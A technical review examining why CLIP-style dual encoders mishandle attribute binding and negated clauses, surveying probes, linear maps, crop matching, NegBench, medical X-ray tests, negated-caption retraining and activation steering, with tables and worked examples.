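Kamath and colleagues then compared reconstruction with image matching, using pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word. When the language model failed to rebuild either caption, the larger CLIP model chose at least one wrong image 96% of the time. When it rebuilt both, CLIP still chose at least one wrong image 59% of the time. They conclude that a recoverable caption is necessary for correct matching but not sufficient.

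The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because some kinds of caption may be hard for both encoders. Captions about left and right, for example, are difficult to reconstruct, but the image encoder may also represent left and right poorly. The second figure counts against the first account, since more than half of these pairs failed even though the text vectors contained enough information to rebuild both sentences. The cause of those failures must be the image vectors or the comparison.

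### Reading colours from text and image vectors

The second account, that the clause is lost in the comparison, rests mainly on the colour probes by Koishigarina and colleagues, which succeeded where CLIP's cosine similarity did little better than guessing. As the researchers added objects to the scenes, the probes' accuracy stayed above 80% for text vectors but fell from about 90% to about 60% for image vectors.

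In another experiment, the task was to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Every image contains red objects and spheres, so the task depends on which colour goes with which shape. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. Comparing the same image vectors with captions did no better than chance.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* explains how one vector can hold these pairings. In CLIP, the vector for a scene is roughly a sum of vectors for its objects, such as "red cube" and "blue sphere". In scenes with two objects, such sums account for up to 92% of the variance in text vectors and 84% in image vectors. Sums of separate colour and shape vectors, which don't encode which colour goes with which shape, account for up to 84% and 71%. The pairings therefore make up a fairly small part of the vector.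 A probe can pick out this part, but a cosine over the whole vector can easily miss it.

In *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, Lo (2026) measured the distance between the text vectors of captions describing two coloured objects and those of the same captions with the colours swapped. Across 18 text encoders, the average distance ranged from 0.195 to 0.321. For a small CLIP model it was 0.237, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

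This distance is also the largest possible difference between the two captions' scores on the same image. At CLIP's lowest training temperature of 0.01, a difference one tenth that size would give one caption about ten times the weight of the other. The text vectors therefore differ enough to separate the captions, provided the image vectors differ in a matching direction. This rules out the strongest version of the first account, at least for colours.

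### What a successful probe proves

If a probe can predict an object's colour in scenes it was not trained on, the vector must contain information about that colour. But the probe has learned which combination of the vector's numbers to use, while cosine similarity compares the vectors as they are. A successful probe therefore does not show that the model uses the information when it ranks images.

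A probe's success also doesn't show that training put the information there. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* reports results for the same probes on untrained encoders with random weights. The probes still identified the objects in a scene 60% of the time from text vectors and 71% from image vectors, compared with 100% and 96% for CLIP. A random network usually gives different vectors to different inputs, and a classifier trained on enough examples can use those differences.

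Koishigarina and colleagues also use a low baseline for their CLIP probes, random guessing among eight colours, which is right 12% of the time. A probe that could detect which two colours are in the scene, but not which object has which, would be right about half the time. When they trained encoders to recognise colours without linking them to objects, probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP does better than that, but by a much smaller margin than the comparison with 12% suggests.

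A failed probe is not conclusive either, because a different classifier or more training data might succeed. Similarly, the poor reconstruction of "an orange cat and a brown dog" need not contradict the colour probes, because choosing among eight colours for a known object is far easier than generating a whole sentence word for word.

### A linear map on the text vectors

A stronger test is to change the comparison and see whether the ranking improves. Koishigarina and colleagues did this with LABCLIP, which multiplies every text vector by a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ before comparing it with the image vector:

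$$s_A=\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{A}\mathbf{t}$$

They left both encoders unchanged and trained only the matrix contrastively, with swapped captions as hard negatives. If two captions have the same text vector, multiplying by the matrix gives the same result for both, so no matrix can separate them. An improvement therefore proves that the original text vectors differed in a way that a linear map can use.

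Accuracy at choosing between the true caption and the swapped one rose from 58% to 95% on scenes of simple shapes, and from 50% to 94% on more realistic scenes with animals. Koishigarina and colleagues also compared the directions that the text probes and the image probes used to identify colours. On three datasets, the cosine between them was 0.09 to 0.20 before the map and 0.65 to 0.78 after it. These values roughly measure $\cos\varphi$ and fit the second account well.

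The benefit is smaller on photographs. On the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, a test whose wrong captions are fluent and plausible, the map raised a small CLIP model's accuracy from 62% to 74%, close to NegCLIP's 75%. But this map was trained on COCO, which also supplies SugarCrepe's images. A map trained on captions from CC3M reached 68%, so about half of the improvement depended on the training data. The map also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying single objects.

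Most of these tests compare captions for one image. In image retrieval on COCO, the map raised Recall@1 from 30% to 41%, no better than plain fine-tuning on COCO.

### Matching phrases to parts of the image

Another way to change the comparison is to stop using one vector for the whole picture. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, did this without retraining the encoders. Their method cuts the image into overlapping crops and splits the caption into short phrases. "A black cat and a white dog" becomes "black cat" and "white dog", and the full caption stays in the list as well. The encoders then process every crop and phrase separately. Each phrase receives the score of its best-matching crop, and the method averages these scores:

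$$S(I,T)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\cos(\mathbf{v}_i,\mathbf{t}_j)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the vector of crop $i$, $\mathbf{t}_j$ is the vector of text segment $j$, and $M$ is the number of segments, including the full caption.

Miranda and colleagues tested the method on BiSCoR-Ctrl, a set of computer-generated scenes. Each test item has two images and two captions that contain the same elements in different arrangements. A model passes only if it matches both captions to the right images and both images to the right captions. Random guessing passes 16.7% of the time. Perception Encoder is a newer dual encoder from Meta.

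| | Ordinary cosine, average (%) | Matching phrases to crops, average (%) | Colour (%) | Material (%) | Size (%) | Quantity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Perception Encoder | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 55.5 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.5 | 47.6 | 94.9 | 68.3 | 7.1 | 20.2 |
| SigLIP2, largest | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

The last four columns show the matching method's results by category. The method works very well for colours but performs near or below chance on size and quantity. One likely reason is that a close crop removes the surroundings needed to judge whether an object is large or one of several.

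Miranda and colleagues present the improvement as evidence that the encoders hold more information than the cosine uses. But the method also gives the encoders easier inputs. Neither a crop showing only the black cat nor the phrase "black cat" contains another animal that could be matched with the color. The improvement therefore does not show that the vectors for the whole caption and the whole image contained the pairing of color and animal. An earlier study of the same approach, *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), found that the crops were essential to the gains, so splitting the text is not enough by itself.

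A second experiment by Miranda and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the full image and caption. They trained a small transformer to score matches from the encoders' patch and token vectors, which ordinary retrieval discards. For comparison, they trained the same transformer on only the final text and image vectors, and also fine-tuned the complete encoders while still scoring matches by cosine similarity. The next table shows the BiSCoR-Ctrl results after training on COCO.

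| | CLIP (%) | Perception Encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Both encoders fine-tuned, compared by cosine | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Transformer on the two final vectors | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Transformer on patch and token vectors | 15.1 | 30.0 |

The patch and token vectors evidently contain information about which attributes go with which objects, although CLIP's 15.1% is still just below chance. Training with hard negatives did not help on this test, where NegCLIP scored 1.8% and FSC-CLIP 1.2%.

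The transformer's failure on the final vectors seems to contradict LABCLIP, which recovered the pairings from the same kind of vectors with only a matrix. The transformer was held to a stricter passing criterion, but the difference in training data probably matters more. LABCLIP was trained on synthetic scenes like those in its test, while the transformer was trained on photographs and then tested on synthetic scenes.

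*How can embedding models bind concepts?* suggests why the pairings might not transfer. In one experiment, small networks learned to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its objects' properties. For objects with new combinations of properties, the predicted vectors usually gave the right individual properties, but the predicted image vectors gave the right combinations less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to encode many pairings case by case, so a map that works for some may not work for others.

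### The argument that one vector can never be enough

Both accounts treat the fault as repairable by better training. But in *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that a perfect CLIP-like model is impossible. They argue that if such a model represents the basic content of images correctly, it cannot also represent which attribute belongs to which object, how objects are arranged, or negation. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites this result as a sign that CLIP's errors come partly from a trade-off built into its design.

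The argument about attributes has three steps. Kang and colleagues first derive that the vector for an image of two objects must be the sum of the vectors for the separate objects, rescaled to length 1. They then treat an attribute as a small step towards the vector of the attribute's name, so that a red car is the car vector plus a little of the "red" vector. Finally, they add up the parts. For objects $x$ and $y$ with attributes $a$ and $b$, the sum before rescaling is

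$$(1-\delta)(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{y})+p\,\mathbf{a}+q\,\mathbf{b}$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are constants. Swapping the attributes leaves the sum unchanged, so "a red car and a black ball" and "a black car and a red ball" have the same vector.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on premises that a real system need not accept.

| Premise | Does an image search need it? |
|---|---|
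| Each text and each image has one vector of length 1, and the score is their cosine | Yes, if it uses a dual encoder like CLIP |
| An image scores higher with the name of an object it contains than with the name of one it does not | Yes, for ordinary searches |
| The vector for two objects is exactly the rescaled sum of their separate vectors | No |
| An attribute moves the vector of every object in the same direction | No |
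| A text has a lower cosine with its negation than any other text has | No |

The third premise does not follow from the second. To derive it, Kang and colleagues look for the vector that maximizes the total score for the objects in the image minus the total score for all other objects. But for a search to work, the objects in the image only have to score higher than the others, and many vectors satisfy that.

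Here is an invented counterexample. Let $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 for a car and a ball. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be another such vector, perpendicular to both, that records which object is red. I omit the colour vectors, which are the same in both scenes. The two scenes then have the vectors

$$\mathbf{v}_1=\frac{\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{y}+0.5\,\mathbf{p}}{1.5},\qquad \mathbf{v}_2=\frac{\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{y}-0.5\,\mathbf{p}}{1.5}$$

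Both scenes have a cosine of 0.67 with "car" and with "ball", and 0 with any object whose vector is perpendicular to these three. If each caption has the same vector as its scene, it scores 1 with the right image and 0.78 with the other. The only drawback is that "car" scores 0.67, while an exact sum would give 0.71.

Lo proves the general point for objects and their attributes. Vectors of 512 numbers can represent every scene of up to 256 objects so that the objects in it outrank all others and its own caption outranks every other caption. Any proof that these tasks are impossible therefore needs an additional premise. However, Lo's proof chooses the vectors freely, so it does not show that an encoder could learn them.

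*How can embedding models bind concepts?* adds practical evidence from dual encoders trained from scratch on synthetic scenes. In the largest experiment, which had 125,000 possible objects, accuracy at identifying unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect when training covered 40% of the objects instead of 30%. The successful models combined properties by something close to multiplication, which, unlike simple addition, gives each combination its own vector.

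Lo's result does not cover relations or negation. In their argument about relations, Kang and colleagues also choose the vectors by maximising total scores, so the argument has the same weakness. For negation, they require the negation of a text to be less similar to that text than to anything else. With their other conditions, this forces the negation's vector to be the exact opposite of the original text's vector. "Not a cat" and "not a dog" would then be exactly as similar as "a cat" and "a dog", although they require the two negations to be more similar.

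For an image search to work, the query "a van with no text" only needs to score higher with a plain van than with a lettered one. Suppose a vector's first number stands for the van and its second for lettering. The plain van could be (0.8, −0.6) and the lettered van (0.8, 0.6). A query with the vector (0.8, −0.6) scores 1 with the plain van and 0.28 with the lettered one. The opposite query, "a van with text", could be (0.8, 0.6). Its cosine with the first query is 0.28, so the search can work without opposite queries having a cosine of −1.

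A single vector can still make small details hard to use. Lo analyses a model that gives each coloured object a vector and adds the vectors up. Changing the colour of one object among $k$ changes the score by about $1/k$, and swapping two colours changes it by about $2/k$. In a simulation, the effect of a swap fell from 0.50 with four objects to 0.25 with eight. This applies only to models that add vectors this way, but CLIP's vectors are roughly such sums, so a pivotal clause may well lose influence as a description gets longer.

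Kang and colleagues' remedy is useful whether or not the impossibility argument holds. It computes the cosine between every text token and every image patch, and a small convolutional network turns this grid into a score. On WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%, the method reached 62.6% accuracy, compared with 30.5% for CLIP. A learned score based on the final text and image vectors reached 25.4%.

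That also suggests, but does not prove, that the final vectors lack the information. When Kang and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a small transformer on the same grid, accuracy was only 29.4%. A learned comparison can therefore fail even when its input contains the answer, and Miranda and colleagues' transformer on the final vectors may have failed for the same reason.

### What each account predicts for the van

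Suppose the image of the van with lettering ranks first, and a separate check shows that the image vectors encode the lettering. The two accounts then lead to different predictions about a pair of queries that differ only in whether they end "there is no text on the van" or "there is text on the van".

| Test | The text vector loses the clause | The comparison fails to use the clause |
|---|---|---|
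| Distance between the two text vectors | Close to zero | Clearly above zero |
| Probe for "text" against "no text", tested on new sentences | Close to guessing | Well above guessing |
| Linear map on text vectors, trained on other examples | Does not help | Can put the plain van first |

The distance between text vectors is the easiest to measure but the hardest to interpret. Any change of wording moves the vector a little, so the distance should be compared with the effect of a rewording that keeps the meaning. The probe is more informative, provided that encoders with random weights are used as a baseline. The linear map is the best test, because it measures the ranking directly and cannot separate queries that have the same vector.

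For colours in simple scenes, the results with the linear map clearly favour the second account, that the information is lost in the comparison. The reconstruction results suggest that CLIP's text vectors may lose more information about relations, numbers and negation, but they cannot show how much. None of these experiments tested a linear map on clauses like "there is no text", so the colour results do not show where the clause is lost in the van case.

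Matching phrases to crops would not settle it either. The method scores each phrase by its best crop, and even the lettered van has crops without lettering, such as one of a wheel. "No text on the van" could match such a crop very well even though the van has text. To test that something is absent, the method would have to check every relevant part of the van.

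## Negated clauses: what the model encodes and how it can be made to count

The pivotal clause in the van query is negated, which adds a difficulty that clauses about colour or position do not have. A model that mostly matches nouns treats "no text on the van" as a mention of text, so the clause can make the lettered van rank higher than it would without the clause.

### NegBench

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) built NegBench, a benchmark that tests how well models understand negation. It has 79,239 test items in 18 variations and covers photographs, video clips, chest X-rays and generated images. For each photograph, they chose an absent object that often appears with the objects present, such as a toaster missing from a kitchen. This makes a fairer test than choosing an object that rarely appears in such scenes.

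In the retrieval task, a sentence such as "There is no dog in the image" was added before or after an ordinary caption, and a language model reworded the result. OpenAI's CLIP ranked the labelled COCO photograph in its top five for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones. For CLIP models trained on two other web collections, LAION-400M and DataComp, this share fell by 7.7 and 7.6 percentage points, respectively.

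These losses measure how far the mention of an absent object pulls the text vector away from the right photograph. They do not prove that the models got the negation wrong, because a model could avoid them by ignoring the clause. The original caption already describes the right photograph, and the added clause is also true of most of the others, so it does little to identify the target.

A harder version uses generated pairs of images that differ in whether one object is present. On this version, NegCLIP lost 23.0 points, and ConCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on negated captions, lost 18.0. A model can still succeed by returning both images among its five results, so even this version does not require it to choose between them.

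The second task is multiple choice. The model receives one picture and four descriptions and must score the right description highest. Guessing is right 25% of the time. The best overall result on COCO, a collection of photographs, was CLIP's 39%, but accuracy differed greatly between types of question. In *Negation Through Affirmation*, Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) reran the same CLIP model and sorted the questions by the form of the correct answer.

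| Form of the correct answer | COCO (%) | VOC2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| This image includes A | 69.1 | 82.6 |
| This image includes A but not B | 39.3 | 59.0 |
| This image does not include B | 6.8 | 3.3 |

A score of 3.3% is far below guessing, so the model must be consistently using the wrong information. In one example from Pokhrel and colleagues, the picture contains a tennis racket and no car, but CLIP chose "No tennis racket is present in this image" over the correct "A car is not included in this image". Without the negations, the choice is between a racket and a car, and the racket matches the picture better. Alhamoud and colleagues call this tendency affirmation bias.

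Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP models with 86 million to 632 million parameters, as well as SigLIP, and found that neither larger size nor SigLIP's newer training method improved performance. In tests by Pokhrel and colleagues, a large SigLIP2 model scored 25.1% on the COCO questions, about the same as guessing. LLaVA, a multimodal language model, did much better, but it does not compare a single image vector with a single text vector.

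### Negation in chest X-rays

Medical models can struggle with negation, even though radiology reports often say that a disease is absent. NegBench tests this with pairs of statements about X-rays. In the control task, the model chooses between two conditions, such as lung opacity and a collapsed lung. In the negation task, it chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy was 15.8 points lower on the negation task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH. The CONCH result is weaker evidence because that model is designed for microscope images of tissue.

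*Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides better evidence from three models made for chest X-rays. Kim and Lee scored every X-ray against both "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random image that fits the statement scores higher than a random image that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

If a model ignored the word "no", both statements would rank the images in the same order. Every pair that the first statement ranks correctly would then be wrong under the second, so

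$$\text{AUC}_{\text{no disease}} = 1-\text{AUC}_{\text{disease}}$$

The table compares this prediction with the results on ChestXray14, a large public collection.

| | "There is [disease]" | Predicted if "no" is ignored | "There is no [disease]" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.313 | 0.340 |
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.189 | 0.429 |

KAD and MedKLIP come within 0.03 of the prediction, so the negation has almost no effect on their rankings. CARZero responds to it, but too weakly to rank healthy lungs first.

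Kim and Lee then fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions, training them both to pick the right statement for an X-ray and to pick the right X-ray for a statement. CARZero's score on the negated statements rose to 0.836 on ChestXray14 and from 0.393 to 0.859 on Open-I, which it had not trained on. On PadChest, another outside collection, MedKLIP's score barely changed (from 0.480 to 0.490). The method also adds new layers that let text and image exchange information, so the gains do not come from the questions alone.

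### Negation in the training captions

People usually caption a picture with what it shows. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a negation word in 0.70% of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, a dataset used to train open versions of CLIP. Negation words made up 0.08% of all words in the captions. By comparison, 17.9% of the descriptions in ImageCoDe contain a negation.

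Rarity is only part of the explanation. At a rate of 0.70%, a batch of 32,768 captions would contain about 230 with a negation. But many of those negations don't describe the picture, as in "How to change a car battery WITHOUT losing settings", an example from Park and colleagues. Even when a negation does describe the picture, the batch rarely contains a near-identical caption without it, so training does little to make the model use it.

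Park and colleagues also tested CLIP on portraits, each with two captions that differ only in a negation, for example about whether the person is wearing glasses. Across 40 attributes, a large CLIP model chose the right caption 60.8% of the time, after a correction for how common each attribute is, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Retraining on negated captions

If the captions lack useful negations, developers can generate some. What the model learns from these negated captions depends on whether they are true or false. *Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes two cases. For a photograph of a dog on grass, presence-based negation denies something in the picture ("no dog on the grass"), so the caption is false. Absence-based negation denies something missing from the picture ("a dog on the grass, without a ball"), so the caption is true.

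ConCLIP was trained on CC-Neg, a dataset that pairs each image with its caption and a false version that negates one of the objects. Because every negated caption in the dataset is false, a model can succeed by lowering the score of any text that contains a negation word. ConCLIP scores 99.7% on CC-Neg's test, but the same shortcut works on that test. Park and colleagues point out that a model without access to the images can beat vision-language models on such tests.

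ConCLIP seems to have learned the shortcut. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated phrasings for each of several objects and plotted their text vectors. ConCLIP's negated captions all clustered around one point, whichever object was negated. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, by Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, shows the effect on a search, in which ConCLIP returned pictures of a toilet for a query about a kitchen with no fridge.

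Park and colleagues trained their model, NegationCLIP, on the second kind, captions whose negations are true of the image. A language model names an object that would be plausible in the scene, a multimodal language model checks that the object is missing, and the language model adds its absence to the caption. A second set of captions, made from questions about images that were answered "no", adds negated actions and attributes. Together, the two methods produced 229,000 image-text pairs. Training on these pairs allows the opposite shortcut, because a model can match a true caption to its image while ignoring the negated part.

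Omni-NegCLIP trains on both false and true negated captions. Its loss lowers the false captions' scores with the image, raises the true captions' scores, and pushes the true captions' vectors away from those of the original captions. The next table shows Xu's results for small models. NegRefCOCOg, a test by Park and colleagues, gives the model a negated phrase and two regions of a photograph that show the same type of object. The phrase fits only one region. Guessing would be right half the time on either test.

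| | Negated captions in training | CC-Neg (%) | NegRefCOCOg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | almost none | 65.7 | 57.7 |
| ConCLIP | false | 99.7 | 55.2 |
| NegationCLIP | true | 66.2 | 63.9 |
| Omni-NegCLIP | both | 99.6 | 64.6 |

Training on one kind of negation did not carry over to the other. ConCLIP did slightly worse than plain CLIP on NegRefCOCOg, and NegationCLIP hardly improved on CC-Neg. NegRefCOCOg is the more relevant test for image search because the model has to choose between images for one text. But it has only 440 items, and Omni-NegCLIP beat NegationCLIP by three of them. Combining the two kinds of caption therefore avoided ConCLIP's failure but has not clearly improved on training with true captions alone.

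Xu also found that tuning only the first six of the text encoder's 12 layers worked better than tuning all of them, and suggests that early layers are better at tracking what a negation applies to. On NegRefCOCOg, tuning six layers scored 64.6% and tuning all 12 scored 63.2%. That is a difference of six items, which is too small to support the explanation.

Alhamoud and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They started with about 10 million image-text pairs from CC12M, a collection of captioned web images. A language model listed objects that were mentioned and objects that were plausible but missing, an object detector checked both lists against the image, and the language model then wrote about 30 million captions with negations. Another 40 million captions form multiple-choice questions with one right and three wrong descriptions of the same image. The combined loss is

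$$L=\alpha L_{\text{contrastive}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{choice}}$$

where $L_{\text{choice}}$ is small when the right description scores well above the other three. This supplies the near-identical captions that ordinary batches lack. The table shows the results for CLIP on COCO.

| Fine-tuning data | Recall@5, original captions (%) | Recall@5, negated captions (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
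| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CC12M with its own captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| CC12M with negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice questions | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Fine-tuning on negated captions raises recall on negated queries by 9.8 points. Fine-tuning on CC12M's own captions gives 6.5 points, so about two thirds of the gain is unrelated to negation. The remaining 3.3 points nearly close the gap between original and negated queries, but a model that learned to ignore negated clauses would also close it.

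The multiple-choice questions raise accuracy further, partly because they have the same format as the test, but they make retrieval worse. The drop in retrieval is moderate with $\alpha=0.99$, as in the last row. With $\alpha=0$, multiple-choice accuracy reaches 59.4%, but Recall@5 on original captions falls to 33.9%.

Other methods change how captions are made or the geometry of the vectors. *TNG-CLIP* (2025) makes negated captions without a language model by taking the object to negate from a similar image-text pair during training. *HANCLIP* (2026) raises SmartCLIP's Recall@1 for image retrieval on NegBench from 43.8% to 46.3%. All these retrieval figures share a weakness in how the benchmark counts successes.

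### What Recall@K counts as an error

NegBench labels one photograph as correct for each query. For "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight", many photographs in COCO match just as well, but Recall@K counts them as errors.

Sammani and colleagues instead use Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as the judge. It first checks whether the image fits the scene and, only if it does, whether the negated object is present. A result counts as fully correct if the image fits and the object is absent.

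The table shows the first result for each NegBench query on COCO. CLIP-CC12M is the model that Alhamoud and colleagues retrained. The last column gives the share of fitting results that also satisfy the negation, calculated by dividing the third column by the second.

| | Recall@1 (%) | Fits the scene (%) | Also respects the negation (%) | Third column divided by second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
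| CLIP | 24 | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| ConCLIP | 26 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 |
| NegCLIP | 37 | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 28 | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |

CLIP's first result is fully correct for 40.3% of the queries but is the labelled image for only 24%. Incomplete labels therefore account for at least 16 percentage points of its apparent failure rate.

The last column suggests that NegCLIP's wide lead has little to do with better understanding of negation. If NegCLIP respected the negation exactly as often as CLIP does among fitting results, its fully correct share would be 52.9%, close to the actual 53.1%. Almost the entire gain of 12.8 points comes from finding the right kind of scene more often. NegCLIP had an advantage there because it was fine-tuned on COCO, which also supplies the test images. By the same calculation, about 2.3 of CLIP-CC12M's 3.5 points come from better scene matching and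 1.2 from respecting the negation more often.

The rates in the last column are also less impressive than they look, because a negated object is often absent by chance. One query is for a man doing a skateboard trick with no handbag visible, and few pictures of skateboarders include a handbag. If 85% of the images that fit a scene lack the object, a search that ignored the negated clause would also score 85%. NegBench chooses plausible objects to negate, which makes chance absence less common but does not eliminate it. A useful baseline would be to delete the negated clause, run the search again and give the results to the same judge.

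The judge can also make mistakes, though its size made little difference here. A smaller Qwen3-VL model gave rates of 84% for CLIP and 85% for NegCLIP.

Medical collections can have the opposite problem, where the labels make wrong results count as correct. Many reports do not mention a given finding, and a benchmark may then label it absent. *CXR-Retrieve* (2026) reports that scores on negated queries fell substantially for all the methods it tested when a result counted as correct only if the label explicitly confirmed the absence.

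### What the probe detects

Sammani and colleagues asked whether CLIP already encodes negation, rather than lacking it as retraining assumes. They took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model negate each one in varied wording, and passed both versions through CLIP's text encoder, recording the end marker's vector at every layer. They then trained a linear classifier on these vectors to tell original from negated captions and tested it on held-out captions.

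The classifier was right at least 99% of the time at the fourth layer for three CLIP models of different sizes. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers than in the earliest and latest ones.

This is compatible with the plots by Alhamoud and colleagues, even though CLIP's affirmative and negated captions overlapped in them. The plots show only the directions in which the vectors vary most, while a classifier can use a small but consistent difference in any direction. The plots also show the encoder's final output, which comes after the layers where the classifier worked best.

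The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the task only requires detecting a negation word. A vector with one number that is high whenever "no", "not" or "without" occurs would be enough, even if it held no information about what the word applies to. ConCLIP shows that a model can encode the presence of negation without encoding much about what is negated. Its vectors for negated captions are far from those for affirmative ones, so a classifier could separate them easily, but they barely differ when the captions deny different objects.

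A stricter probe would have to separate "a dog but no cat" from "a cat but no dog". Both contain the same words and one negation, so a detector for "no" couldn't tell them apart. For the van query, a similar pair might be "a van with a logo but no text" and "a van with text but no logo". Success on such pairs, tested with objects that weren't in the probe's training data, would show that the vector encodes which item is negated.

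### Steering the text encoder

Sammani and colleagues also used the classifier to change the encoder's output. The classifier's weights define a direction that points from original captions towards negated ones. Let $\mathbf{w}_l$ be this direction at layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and let $\mathbf{h}_l$ be the end marker's vector. Whenever a query contains a negation, they replace that vector with

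$$\mathbf{h}'_l=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}_l+\alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_l\rVert\,\mathbf{w}_l$$

The factor $\lVert\mathbf{h}_l\rVert$ keeps the new vector at roughly its old length. The method applies the change at every layer with $\alpha=0.13$. Larger values of $\alpha$ distorted the rest of the meaning and made retrieval worse. The method needs no images and no retraining of CLIP.

They tested it on SimpleNeg, a set of 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", with 25,000 COCO photographs as candidates. The table shows how often judges of three sizes rated the first result fully correct.

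| | Largest judge (%) | Middle judge (%) | Smallest judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 |
| ConCLIP | 30.7 | 31.7 | 30.9 |
| NegCLIP | 46.0 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3 | 53.7 | 54.0 |

Steering raises CLIP's score from 44.9% to 54.3%, about as much as retraining on millions of negated captions does. Which method scores higher depends on the judge. NegCLIP's large lead on NegBench almost disappears here, although these candidates also come from COCO. ConCLIP scores far below CLIP here but scored slightly above it on NegBench's longer captions. Its collapse evidently depends on the wording, and Alhamoud and colleagues note that its training relied heavily on a single sentence pattern.

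It is not obvious why steering works, because the added direction is the same for every query. Suppose that the change were made only at the last layer. If we ignore a final rescaling, the new text vector would be a mixture of the old vector $\mathbf{t}$ and a fixed vector $\mathbf{u}$, and the score of an image $\mathbf{v}$ would be

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}+\beta\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

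where $\beta$ is a positive number. The second term favours the same images whether the query says "no dog" or "no cat", so it cannot penalise the particular object that the query denies. Steering at earlier layers can do more, because the end marker's vector determines how much attention it pays to each word in the layers that follow. A changed vector might draw less information from the denied noun. Sammani and colleagues did not trace this, so it remains a guess.

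The SimpleNeg scores also combine the judge's answers to the two questions, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from better scenes and how much from respecting the negation.

Another test used 10 queries about unusual scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors, with 10 suitable and 10 unsuitable generated images for each. Steered CLIP ranked a suitable image first for 8 queries, plain CLIP for 6, NegCLIP and CLIP-CC12M for 5 each, and ConCLIP for none. Sammani and colleagues take this as a sign that retraining harms generalization, but two of the three retrained models trail plain CLIP by only one query.

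### Removing a concept and rejecting it

Another approach corrects the score directly, using a separate vector for the denied content. Only one of the two ways to do this makes the clause count. Kim and colleagues argue that an earlier method, which removes the denied concept's direction from the text vector, dilutes the concept without rejecting it.

The earlier two-number vectors show the difference. The plain van is at (0.8, −0.6) and the lettered van is at (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the text encoder ignores "no" and gives the query the vector (0.8, 0.6).

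| Query vector | Score with plain van | Score with lettered van |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), negation ignored | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| (0.8, 0), lettering removed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.8, −0.3), lettering rejected | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Removing the lettering stops the clause from doing harm, but the two vans then score the same. The plain van ranks first only when the second number becomes negative.

CLIPGlasses, the method in *Not Just What's There*, aims for rejection. It leaves CLIP unchanged and adds two small modules. The first, called Lens, receives the text encoder's early and final outputs and predicts a vector for the denied content. For "no dog", its training target is CLIP's vector for "This image shows a dog". The second, called Frame, predicts how strongly to penalise images that match that vector. If $\mathbf{n}$ is the predicted vector, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ is the strength,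 then the score is essentially

$$S=\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\lambda\,\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

A classifier switches the second term off for texts without a negation. For the van query, and with the same $\lambda$ for both images, the plain van's lead becomes

$$\mathbf{t}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_P-\mathbf{v}_L)+\lambda\,\mathbf{n}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_L-\mathbf{v}_P)$$

The last term is positive if the lettered van matches "text on the van" better than the plain one does. The method therefore replaces a negated comparison, which CLIP handles badly, with an affirmative one. The method can't help if the image vectors don't encode the lettering.

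Frame takes the image as input as well as the text, so it has to run for every candidate. If $\lambda$ depended only on the text, the score would be an ordinary dot product with the corrected vector $\mathbf{t}-\lambda\mathbf{n}$, and a search engine could use its stored image vectors as usual. Removing the image from Frame's input lowered the result on CC-Neg by only 2.8 points, which may be an acceptable loss for a faster search.

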